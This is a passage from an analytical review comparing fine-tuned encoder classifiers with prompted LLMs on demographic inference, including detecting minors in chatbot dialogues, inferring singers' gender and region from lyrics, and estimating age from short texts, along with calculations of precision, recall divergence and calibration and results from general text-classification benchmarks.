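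The encoder flagged about 785 dialogues, close to the true number of 833, but about 255 of them involved adults. Those adults were concentrated toward the bottom of the flagged list. Given the encoder's AP of 0.815, precision at the ranks of the minors it flagged must have averaged at least 0.87, even if every missed minor ranked just below the cut-off, compared with 0.67 at the cut-off itself. A provider could therefore have flagged fewer users with greater confidence by using only the top of the list.

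Changing the cut-off would not have brought the encoder level with Gemini. A higher cut-off would not have flagged any more minors, so F1 could not exceed 0.78 even if every flag were correct. To match Gemini, a lower one would have had to flag nearly all of the 300 missed minors and hardly any more adults. The encoder's ranking must also have been worse than Gemini's, probably by more than the AP scores suggest. Gemini's ranking used its stated confidence, and models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves many dialogues tied and can lower AP.

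### When few users are minors

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of users who are minors. Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the share of adults whom the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The test set has equal numbers of minors and adults, so the false positive rate F can be calculated from the published precision P and the recall R as R(1 − P)/P. For the encoder, this is 0.636 × 0.326 / 0.674, or about 0.31. If 5% of users were minors, a group of 1,000 would have 50 minors and 950 adults. The encoder would flag about 32 of the minors and 292 of the adults, so only about 10% of the people it flagged would be under 18.

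| Method | Minors flagged, of 50 | Adults flagged, of 950 | Precision at 5% minors | Precision at 10% minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 32 | 292 | 10% | 19% |
| Gemini, prompted directly | 44 | 170 | 21% | 35% |
| Aegis safeguard model, fine-tuned | 26 | 58 | 31% | 49% |
| Full system | 45 | 59 | 43% | 62% |

Minors make up closer to 10% of users on some large services. Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) put them at about 10% of the service's 20 million users.

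When 5% of users are minors, the fine-tuned safeguard model overtakes direct prompting on precision and on F1 (0.39 to 0.33). It does so by flagging few people, and it misses almost half of the minors. Gemini could probably have made a similar trade by flagging only the dialogues on which it was most confident, so the table compares cut-offs as much as models. AP does not depend on a cut-off, but it would also fall because it depends on prevalence. A random order would have an AP of about 0.05 at that prevalence.

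Small differences in F1 on a balanced test set can become large differences in precision when few users are minors. When Zhang and colleagues removed the retrieved cases and other supporting context from the full system, F1 fell from 0.920 to 0.894. The share of adults wrongly flagged rose from about 6% to 14%, so if 5% of users were minors, precision would fall from 43% to 26%. Another variant, which no longer had to trace its evidence to the user's words, had an F1 of 0.900, also lower than the full system's, but its precision at the same prevalence would be higher, at 47%.

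These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same outside the benchmark. The real rate of false alarms could be lower, because the test adults were chosen to resemble teenagers, while real adults often ask about mortgages or their children. It could also be higher if one flagged conversation were enough to restrict an account. If the full system had an independent 6% chance of flagging an adult in each conversation, an adult with ten conversations would have a 46% chance of being flagged at least once. Errors about the same person are not independent, as the pooled results on political party showed, but a provider would still need a rule for combining conversations.

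A system may also fail to check a user's age. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately on 192 requests, half of which called for an age check. With their best instructions, the system ran the check on 86% of the requests that called for one. If the same rate held for the minors in the main test, about 78% would be both checked and identified, instead of 90%.

### Human readers and LLM-written dialogues

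Fifty non-expert adults aged 20 to 30 classified 40 of the test dialogues, a sample weighted towards difficult ones. Their average accuracy was 72.6%, with 83% on easy dialogues and 55% on borderline ones. Their majority answer was right for 87% of the 38 dialogues without a tie.

The full system classified 60%, 77.5% and 65% of the same 40 dialogues correctly in its three runs, compared with 92% of the whole test set. With so few dialogues, each of the three lower scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. Despite this, the readers' majority was significantly more accurate than the system in the two weaker runs, in which the system also did worse than the average reader. The system's high overall score must come largely from dialogues that are easier than these.

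The easier dialogues may be especially easy for an LLM to classify because an LLM wrote them. A model portraying a 15-year-old without stating her age will include details that models associate with 15-year-olds, such as mock exams and a strict mother. Gemini probably makes the same associations. Real teenagers also ask for recipes and help with code, and some write more formally than older people, like the 17-year-old in Brianne Lee's test with exam answers. Real conversations will therefore often leave the user's age unclear, which lowers the best possible accuracy.

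The textbook half of the benchmark has another weakness, because a parent checking homework could ask the same question as a pupil. Synthetic text could also help an encoder, which could learn the generator's habits, but using different topics for training and test data limits this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not directly show how their system would perform on a real platform. A fairer test would use real conversations from users whose ages the provider had verified.

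### Age prediction in products

Chatbot companies already predict users' ages but have published little about how well their methods work. OpenAI set out its plans for ChatGPT in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The model therefore seems to make some use of conversation text, along with account and usage data that no text classifier in this field has.

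Other companies also rely on account data. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) describes a Google model that uses searches and the categories of YouTube videos watched. The chat platform Discord, in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, lists signals such as account age and whether the account has a payment method, and rules out reading messages. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* mentions only "indicators of minor activity".

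The only public error rate appears to come from a leak. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* (The Decoder) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The same article puts the number of under-18s on ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so at that rate roughly 12 million would be treated as adults. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Commission programme, gives a total of about 900 million weekly users, which makes minors about 11% of users.

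A miss rate of 12% means a recall of 88%, the same as directly prompted Gemini had on the synthetic dialogues. But flagging more people can raise recall, and OpenAI has not published the share of adults it wrongly flags. With some 800 million adult users, each percentage point of adults wrongly flagged would put 8 million of them in the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were being put in the teenage version after the rollout.

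When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it chooses the more protective teenage version, whereas Zhang and colleagues' system answers "adult". OpenAI's choice makes sense if a false alarm is easy to correct. An adult in the teenage version keeps the account and can prove their age to Persona, a verification company, with a selfie or an identity document. Google offers a similar remedy. A false alarm is more disruptive at Anthropic, which disables the account until the user passes a check by the verification company Yoti. Precision therefore matters more for Anthropic, and it is also harder to achieve, because minors are probably rarer on a service that admits only adults.

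Appeals can help a provider estimate how many adults it wrongly flags as minors, though some of those adults will not appeal. Appeals provide almost no information about the minors it misses, who have no reason to complain. To estimate how many it misses, the provider needs to verify the ages of a sample of accounts, regardless of what the classifier predicted for them.

None of these companies has disclosed whether it uses a fine-tuned encoder, a prompted LLM or another kind of model, where its training labels come from, how it sets the cut-off, or how often it mistakes adults for minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced published tests of how its models respond to under-18s on sensitive subjects, but these do not measure whether ChatGPT identifies under-18s correctly.

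## Studies that test prompted models with no trained comparison

Some studies publish detailed error rates for prompted LLMs but train no classifier on the same texts. This makes a low score hard to interpret, because a song or an exam answer may contain little evidence of who wrote it. A fine-tuned encoder's accuracy would give a rough estimate of how much evidence the texts contain, and its errors on each group would help show whether a prompted model's weak results for some groups come from the model or the data.

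### Singers' gender and region

Lafargue and colleagues collected the lyrics of 10,808 songs by 2,973 solo artists. They translated the non-English lyrics into English because grammar can reveal a singer's gender in some languages. In Spanish, for example, a man sings "estoy cansado" and a woman "estoy cansada", but both translate to "I'm tired". They then drew two test sets, one with 600 songs from each of six world regions, using region as a stand-in for ethnicity, and another with 1,000 songs by men and 1,000 by women.

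One study prompted seven open models zero-shot, with five versions of the prompt. The largest, Mistral-24B, scored highest, with 76% on gender and 44% on region. The smallest, DeepSeek-1.5B, scored at most 56% on gender and 21% on region, only a little better than chance.

Some of the errors come from the labels, so better analysis of the lyrics would not prevent them. A singer may not have written the song, and the researchers left out bands but kept songs with guest artists. Several models attributed Eminem's "Beautiful Pain" to a woman, probably because the Australian singer Sia performs part of it.

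Lafargue and colleagues suggest that North America, the answer most of the models favoured, is a default that models abandon only when they find a clear clue to another region. The results for songs by Hayley Westenra, a New Zealander, fit this explanation. The models chose Oceania 9% of the time across all her songs, but 90% of the time for the one that mentions New Zealand's Waiapu River. When the researchers asked the models to rate each song's cultural references, songs with low ratings were more likely to get the answer "North America" (a correlation of −0.31).

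A model's default toward one region can outweigh real evidence in the lyrics. Suppose a model behaves as if half of all songs came from North America and a tenth from each of the other regions. If a song contains a clue that is four times as common in Oceanian lyrics as in North American ones, the odds of Oceania against North America are 4 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the model still answers "North America".

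This default would often have been right on the original collection, where most of the songs were by North American singers, so the overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. Lafargue and colleagues point out that they could have found it only with a balanced test set or by looking at recall. An obvious remedy would be to state in the prompt that the six regions are equally common, but they do not describe trying this.

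### Recall by group

To summarise how much a model's recall differs between groups, Lafargue and colleagues introduced a measure they call Recall Divergence (RD). For K groups with recalls R₁ to R_K and an average recall of R̄,

RD = (1/K) Σ |R_k − R̄| / R̄.

Suppose a model finds 90% of the members of one group, 40% of a second and 20% of a third. The average recall is 0.5, and the three recalls differ from it by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing these differences by 0.5 gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and their mean, 0.53, is the RD. A model with the same recall for every group would have an RD of zero.

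The table shows the results for two of the prompts. The explanation prompt asked the model to give keywords and reasons for its answers. The corrected prompt told it not to judge ethnicity by a song's theme or emotions.

| Model | Region accuracy, explanation prompt | Region RD, explanation prompt | Region accuracy, corrected prompt | Region RD, corrected prompt | Gender RD, explanation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
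| DeepSeek-1.5B | 19% | 0.40 | 21% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 27% | 0.60 | 29% | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-12B | 41% | 0.45 | 41% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Llama-8B | 32% | 0.69 | 42% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | 30% | 0.77 | 32% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 41% | 0.49 | 44% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-7B | 33% | 0.60 | 33% | 0.61 | 0.25 |

Ministral-8B was the most uneven on region. Its average recall was 0.30, so an RD of 0.77 means that its recall for a region was typically 23 points above or below that average. Gender has only two groups, so with an average recall of 0.65 and an RD of 0.41, the two recalls must be about 0.92 and 0.38. The model answered "woman" too often, so the higher recall is for women and the lower is for men, a gap that its accuracy of 65% does not show.

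RD measures only how uneven recall is across groups, so a bad model can score well. Picking regions at random would give a recall of about 17% for each and an RD near zero. This is why DeepSeek-1.5B, which barely beats chance, appears to be the fairest model on region. Lafargue and colleagues make the same point and report RD alongside macro F1. The scale also depends on the number of groups. A model that always gives the same answer has an RD of 1 when there are two groups and 1.67 when there are six, so the gender and region columns can't be compared directly. The recalls are easier to interpret, and a study with six groups can report all six.

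Lafargue and colleagues developed the corrected prompt by reading the models' explanations of their wrong answers, which relied heavily on theme and emotion. For example, Llama-8B took "A Piece of Ground", a song by the South African singer Miriam Makeba about white settlers, gold and land, for a story of North American colonisation. With the corrected prompt, it chose Africa. The new prompt also lowered Llama-8B's RD on region from 0.69 to 0.46 and raised its accuracy from 32% to 42%.

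The correction doesn't account for all of Llama-8B's ten-point change, because the corrected prompt also dropped the request for explanations. A third prompt, with neither the request nor the correction, brought Llama-8B to 38%, so six of the ten points came from dropping the request. The paper doesn't report RD for this third prompt, so the change in RD can't be divided the same way. For the other models, the change in RD was within or close to the margin of error.

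### What an encoder would show about the lyrics

An encoder trained on the same translated lyrics would help show whether Mistral-24B's 44% on region is close to the best the lyrics allow. If the encoder reached 70%, the prompted models would be missing a lot of evidence. A score of 45% would mean that the lyrics probably contain little evidence beyond what Mistral-24B already used. That conclusion would be less certain, because an encoder's score is only a lower bound on how well region can be predicted from the lyrics, and a few hundred songs per region is a small training set.

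The encoder's errors by region would be just as useful. If the encoder, trained on equal numbers of songs from each region, also failed to recognise Oceanian songs, the likely reason would be that they resemble songs from elsewhere once they are in English. If it recognised them easily, the problem would be in the prompted models. There is some evidence for both explanations. The models often misjudged English-language songs by artists from outside North America, which would happen if they treated English as a sign that an artist was American. But all of them did better on longer lyrics, and the North American songs were longer on average, so part of the gap between regions comes from the data.

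Lafargue and colleagues did train one classifier, a decision-tree model, but on emotion scores rather than the songs' words. They used a small encoder to score each song for seven emotional tones, such as anger and joy. They report that the classifier predicted both gender and region better than chance, but they don't say by how much.

Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Global Beats, Local Tongue*, come closer to a trained comparison on lyrics. They predicted whether the soloist or group performing a K-pop song was male or female. They combined frozen embeddings from multilingual models with hand-made features such as the share of English words, and reached a macro F1 of up to 0.76. This score is not comparable with Mistral-24B's accuracy on gender, which is also 0.76. The K-pop dataset has only 21 artists, and BTS and BLACKPINK account for 53 songs, so without an author-disjoint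 split, part of the score could come from recognising the artist.

### Three exam answers

In Lee's test, six models had to match exam answers about happiness to their writers. The test is unusual in having recorded ages, but it has only three texts. The 17-year-old, whose answer was the most formal, wrote that he was "content with life" but unsure whether he was happy. The 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models could use each label only once, so each could get none, one or all three right, but not two.

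| Model | Accuracy with labels | Average stated confidence | Age within three years, no labels | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.94 | 67% | 0.26 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 87% | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 64% | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.35 | 73% | 0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 86% | 0 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.23 | 88% | 0 | +0.02 |

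Three of the six models did no better than chance (0.33), mostly because they attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman. The third column of scores covers only his answer, for which the models had to estimate his age without a list of labels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within three years of his age in only a third of its attempts. Listing the labels makes the task much easier, because a model only has to decide which of the three writers is youngest.

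Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When Lee introduced the answers as coming from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.69. A sentence reminding the models that people may write differently for different readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.84. Neither change had a detectable effect on the three weakest models.

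The study contains more than 3,000 scored responses, but all concern the same three answers. Asking a model forty times about one answer measures its consistency and gives almost no evidence of how it would do on a fourth. Lee describes the work as a case study, not an estimate of how often models go wrong. If formal writing usually does come from older people, a model that follows this rule will usually be right and still fail in this study. The boy whose tweets misled most of Nguyen and colleagues' players is a similar case.

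An encoder trained on exam answers from students of known age could show whether this rule holds. If it also placed the 17-year-old's answer among the older writers, the models' mistake would look like a reasonable guess about an atypical writer. Lee had no such training data, and three texts are too few to test an encoder on. A few hundred answers to the same question would have been enough to test both methods usefully, even if most of the writers were typical for their age.

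Other work suggests that short texts contain little evidence of age. *Too good to be true?* (2020) trained models on short texts that people wrote for the study. On ordinary writing, the best model's age guesses were off by 9.1 years on average, and the best accuracy on gender was 64%. If the age errors followed a bell curve, about one guess in five would be within three years of the truth. By that standard, 0.26 and 0.33 are not bad scores, although a trained model might do better or worse on a teenager than on the average writer.

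### Stated confidence and measured probabilities

Lee asked the six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was correct, though the difference was slight. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship between confidence and correctness, while Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering, and DeepSeek V4 was the most confident and the least accurate.

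With three texts, though, a negative correlation may only mean that a model reported its highest confidence on the one text it consistently misread. GPT-4o's stated confidence worked much better for pooling texts to classify Reddit users by party, where some texts were political and most were not. Stated confidence may reflect whether a text contains evidence but not whether the model is misreading it. Lee's three answers all seem to contain evidence, but the evidence in one of them is misleading.

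Researchers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. If q_k is the probability of the token for label k, the prediction is

p_k = q_k / Σ_j q_j,

where the sum runs over the allowed labels. If "male" has a probability of 0.72 and "female" 0.18, with the rest spread over other words, the prediction is 80% male and 20% female.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few examples and about 300 words from each of several hundred OkCupid profiles written in 2012, then compared its answers with what the users had stated about themselves. They removed profiles containing words that gave away the writer's gender. The model was right about gender for 86% of the profiles, while giving the same answer every time would have been right for 50%. It was right about education for 79% (against 56%), about ethnicity for 82% (against 60%)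 and about whether the user was over 30 for 66% (against 53%). It was right about sexual orientation for only 67%, while always answering "straight" would have been right for 93%, probably because the prompt didn't include how rare the other answers were.

The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. For a prediction of 80% male and 20% female, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if the writer is a man and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if the writer is a woman. Lower scores are better, and a fifty-fifty prediction always scores 0.5. The model averaged 0.27 on gender and 0.53 on age. The age score was slightly worse than that of a constant prediction even though the model's accuracy was 13 points higher, so the model must have been far too confident in many wrong answers.

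This fault is easy to repair with some labelled data. The researchers fitted a curve that converts the model's probabilities into the frequencies with which such answers turned out to be true. The Brier score for age fell to 0.31 and the one for gender to 0.17, while accuracy on both hardly changed. The model had the right information about who was likelier to be over 30, but its probabilities were too extreme. (If the researchers fitted the curve on the same profiles they scored, the improvement is somewhat exaggerated.)

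Measured probabilities have a practical advantage over stated ones because they vary continuously. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B for its confidence when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different values across the whole dataset, and its confidence was 95% for more than half of the reviews. This left few cut-offs for discarding uncertain answers. Discarding 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, and the next cut-off discarded 39.7%.

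The evidence is less clear on which kind of confidence is more accurate. In the same study, the stated values were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons that disagree and finds that the result can depend on the measure used. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on a multiple-choice test was less reliable than measured probability in African languages and about as reliable in English. A study of demographic classification should therefore check whichever kind it uses against known labels. Researchers often have to use stated confidence because several commercial services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's according to Merdjanovska and colleagues, do not return token probabilities.

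The dating-profile experiment could easily have included a fine-tuned encoder, which outputs class probabilities by default. Users had supplied the labels themselves, and the researchers scored at most 1,200 profiles from a much larger collection, which left thousands for training. If the encoder had also scored only 66% on age, as GPT-3.5 did, then 300 words of a dating profile are probably too few to tell people under 30 from people over 30. A score of 80% would have meant that GPT-3.5 was missing evidence in the text.

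### Guessing from a username

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only a username on X and asked for the user's age band, gender, socioeconomic status and politics. For comparison, they had self-reported answers from 1,384 participants in a 2018 survey. With the prompt wording the researchers preferred, GPT-4o was right about gender for 78% of the users and OpenAI's o3 for 79%. For age, the figures were 72% and 90%.

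The high score for age is hard to judge because one of the four age bands ran from 25 to 64. The median user was 33, so always answering "25 to 64" would have been right for well over half of the users. Alizadeh and colleagues compare the scores with random guessing, but not with always giving the most common answer. The score for socioeconomic status has the same problem. They merged the survey's three middle classes into one, so GPT-4o's 88% may be close to what always answering "middle" would score.

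Alizadeh and colleagues' second dataset supports this reading. They created 48 fake accounts, with equal numbers in each age band, and filled them with posts written by GPT-4o. X suspended 21 of the accounts. On the remaining 27, o3 was right about age only 31% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. The researchers attribute the gap in accuracy between the datasets to the richer history of real accounts. That may be part of the reason, but the more even mix of ages would also lower the scores.

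The experiment also mixes looking a person up with inferring something from what they wrote. A model with web access can read the user's posts, but also a profile that states an age, or look at a photograph. The models also answered for suspended accounts, where only the name and picture were visible. They were about as accurate on gender and politics for these accounts as for the others. This suggests that the posts contributed little, though the evidence is weak because there were so few accounts. A name alone can reveal a lot. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of "LindaJohnson1965", which suggests a gender and a year of birth.

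This mixture does not matter to a privacy researcher testing the strongest attack, but it means the scores can't show how much the posts alone reveal. The researchers could have downloaded the posts, removed names and pictures, and given the same text to a prompted model without web access and to an encoder trained on other users. The gap between those scores and the 79% on gender would show how much came from sources other than the text.

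### Why the encoder would not be neutral

An encoder's errors by group depend on its training set. If Lafargue and colleagues had trained one on their original collection, in which most singers were North American, it would have learned to default to North American, as the prompted models did. A reader who saw both methods fail on Oceanian songs might wrongly conclude that the lyrics caused the errors.

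Training on equal numbers of songs from each region removes this default but not every imbalance. The rarest region limits the size of the training set, and a few prolific artists may supply many of its songs. Five artists each contributed at least 30 songs to the balanced test set. An encoder trained on such data could learn what Miriam Makeba sings about rather than what African lyrics have in common. Balancing also leaves topic bias, as Chen and colleagues found with men who wrote about handbags.

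Accurate trained classifiers can still make more errors on one group than another. *PANDORA Talks* (2020) tested a gender classifier, trained on one set of Reddit users, on another set of about 3,000. It classified 89.3% correctly, but misclassified 14.4% of the women and only 8.1% of the men. Younger women were among the users it was most likely to misclassify. The error rates for women and men correspond to an RD of about 0.04, lower than any prompted model's RD on lyrics, although classifying Reddit users is a different task.

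To use an encoder as a check, researchers need to train it more than once. *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data* (2023) fine-tuned BERT on comments from Reddit, Tumblr and a mixture of the two, and compared accuracy for each gender group. For the lyrics, a researcher could train one encoder on the original mix of regions and another on equal numbers of songs from each region, keeping each artist's songs in either the training set or the test set. If recall on Oceanian songs rose sharply with the second encoder, the original training mix would be the cause of the low recall. If recall stayed low with both encoders and the prompted models, the lyrics themselves would be the most likely explanation.

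## What comparisons on other text classification tasks found

Few studies of demographic classification have both trained an encoder and prompted an LLM, but researchers have often compared the two on sentiment, topic, emotion and similar labels. In 2024 fine-tuned encoders usually scored higher. By late 2026 the best prompted models scored about the same as encoders on average, with gaps of up to 20 points either way on single datasets. Encoders tend to score higher when a project has defined its labels in its own way and has plenty of labelled examples, while prompted models tend to do better when a label has its everyday meaning or examples are scarce.

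### Early results in favour of fine-tuning

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, fine-tuned five small pretrained models, including RoBERTa and the newer, related DeBERTa, on four political science tasks. They tested each fine-tuned model on 200 held-out texts and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus zero-shot on the full datasets. The table gives accuracy.

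| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Always guessing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of economic news | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's nomination | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Anger in German political texts | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Three of these four gaps probably come from the prompts or the scoring. The Kavanaugh prompt asked for the "attitudinal stance towards the given text" and did not mention the nomination. A furious tweet about Kavanaugh's critics supports him, but a model that judges tone would label it negative. In the EU dataset, the middle category covers criticism of EU policies and demands for reform, and contains 83% of the texts. The prompt called this category "Pro-Leave demands", so a model that correctly judged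 that a party wanted to reform the EU rather than leave it had no accurate label to choose.

The anger scores look like the result of a coding error. A two-class classifier with 15% accuracy would be 85% accurate with its answers swapped, so Claude and GPT-4 must have detected anger fairly well. The dataset codes anger as 1 and its absence as 0, but the prompt lists "Angry" first, while the label order in the other three prompts matches the codes. A program that converted each answer to its position in the list would have reversed only the anger results. With the answers swapped, the prompted models would score 0.80 to 0.85, still behind the encoders.

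Only the economic news comparison is fair to both sides. In that comparison, the encoder outperforms GPT-4 by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, labelled 1,000 tweets by American news outlets as political or not, and another 1,000 by whether they contained an "exemplar", a person whose case or opinion illustrates a story. A classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, tied with GPT-4 on political tweets and beat every LLM on exemplars. With a generic zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 found only about 10% of the exemplars. The term comes from communication research, and few people use it in this sense. The project also counted foreign news as neither political nor exemplar, because it was studying American politics. A classifier can learn such a rule from labelled examples,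 whereas an LLM's prompt has to include it.

### Everyday labels and project-defined labels

Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, compared prompted and trained models on ten tasks. Some tasks used well-established categories, such as haiku, and others used categories from a single research project, such as passages in science fiction that introduce a strange new technology. They put ten examples in each prompt and tuned every trained model over 50 trials. The prompted models, which included GPT-4o, did about as well as the trained ones on established categories and worse on the new ones.

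*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine zero-shot LLMs with fine-tuned multilingual encoders on 14 test sets in English, Croatian, Slovenian and other languages, and found a similar split. On sentiment in parliamentary speeches, most of the LLMs matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. On the genre of web pages and the topic of news articles and speeches, where the labels follow written codebooks, the encoders beat most of the LLMs. GPT-5 and GPT-4o still had better average ranks (2.29 and 2.36) than the encoders (3.21), where 1 is best.

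The genre result is better evidence about classifying with a codebook than the topic results, because people labelled the genre encoder's training data. An LLM labelled the training data for both topic encoders, so they could only learn an LLM's reading of the codebook. The genre test sets are small, though, with 80 texts in each South Slavic language, and the researchers had removed many of the ambiguous texts from them.

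Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, used four tasks in eight languages, 32 datasets in all. GPT-4, prompted zero-shot, beat the trained classifiers on the sentiment of tweets (3 classes). The trained classifiers won on the topic of Bible verses (6 classes) and on the domain (18) and intent (60) of commands to a voice assistant, and their lead grew with the number of classes. Sentiment was both the most everyday label and the one with the fewest classes, so we can't tell from these results which of the two explains GPT-4's advantage there.

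*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public benchmarks. The encoders' lead did not grow steadily with the number of classes. On the two sentiment benchmarks, the best prompted model was 1.6 points ahead on macro F1 for long film reviews and tied with the best encoder on short phrases. The best encoder led by 3.3 points on news topics, which have four classes, but by only 0.6 on Wikipedia entries, which have 14. The Wikipedia classes, such as companies, villages and films, are hard to confuse. The news classes overlap, since a story about a technology company's profits could be business or technology, and a model can learn how the dataset's makers divided them only from the training examples.

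Project-specific labels can produce large gaps between fine-tuned and prompted models, even recent ones. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, classified 2,000 records of armed conflict by type of event. ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned BERT for texts about conflict, reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for Gemini Flash, the best zero-shot commercial model. Better prompts might narrow this gap. Møller and Aiello (2025), in *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, tested LLM-based methods on 23 social science tasks and advised researchers to avoid simple zero-shot prompts and to fine-tune on task data.

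### How many labelled examples an encoder needs

A label-budget curve plots a trained model's score against the number of labelled examples it was trained on. Researchers can use it to find how many texts they need to label for the trained model to outscore a prompted one. Bucher and Martini trained RoBERTa on 50 to 1,000 examples and found that most of the improvement came by 200 to 500. With more than 200 examples, RoBERTa outscored BART, an older zero-shot model, on all four tasks.

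A recent prompted model is harder for a fine-tuned encoder to overtake. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) drew such curves for DeBERTa against Jev, a commercial "decision model" that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev's maker does not disclose how it works, but Jev is a reasonable stand-in for a prompted LLM, since *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) found that it scored within one point of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

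The table combines these curves with a test by Vajjala and Shimangaud, who fine-tuned a small multilingual encoder on ten examples per class and compared it with GPT-4.

| Task | Classes | Zero-shot model | Labels the encoder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | Jev | Overtook at 100 to 250 |
| Assistant commands by intent (HWU64) | 64 | Jev | Overtook at 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Assistant queries by intent (CLINC150) | 150 | Jev | Not clearly ahead with the full training set |
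| Bible verses by topic | 6 | GPT-4 | More than 5 points ahead with 60 |
| Voice commands by domain | 18 | GPT-4 | More than 5 points ahead with 180 |
| Voice commands by intent | 60 | GPT-4 | About level with 600 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | GPT-4 | Still behind with about 1,800 |

On hate speech and HWU64, DeBERTa overtook Jev at about the same number of labels per class, roughly 35 to 80. At that rate, a project with three classes can label enough examples in a day or two, while one with 64 classes needs thousands. Results on the two intent tasks with about 60 classes also suggest that prompting has improved. An encoder matched GPT-4, a 2023 model, with 600 labels on one task, but needed at least four times as many to pass Jev on the other, although the two comparisons used different languages and training methods.

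CLINC150 is an exception to this pattern, possibly because of how the test was designed. For each text, every system chose from at most 22 options that always included the right one. Jev therefore didn't have to tell apart as many similar labels, which is the hardest part of a task with 150 of them. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026), the LLMs had to choose among all the labels, and the trained classifiers' lead widened on tasks with 60 and 77 classes.

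The early crossing on hate speech probably owes something to how often zero-shot models predict each class. Iqbal and colleagues compared the average of each model's predicted probabilities, q, with the true class shares, π, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |q_k − π_k|.

The distance was 0.23 to 0.27 on hate speech, so the zero-shot models assigned about a quarter of their total probability to the wrong classes. On CLINC150 it was at most 0.033. A hundred labelled posts are enough to estimate roughly how common each of three classes is, and that alone would correct much of the error.

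Results at the smallest label budgets may overstate how well the encoder performs. Researchers usually choose training settings on a separate validation set, and if that set is large, the encoder uses more labels than the stated budget.

### The newest models on both sides

Piccolo and colleagues compared fine-tuned encoders with zero-shot systems on ten datasets of social media posts in five languages, keeping only the labels joy, sadness, anger and fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each dataset with three random seeds, and ran every zero-shot system with four versions of the prompt. They also tested each encoder on the datasets it had not been trained on. The table gives macro F1 for GPT-6 Luna and the stronger encoder.

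| Test set | Training texts | Encoder trained on this dataset | Encoder trained on other datasets | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.778 | 0.517 | 0.563 |
| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 0.797 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
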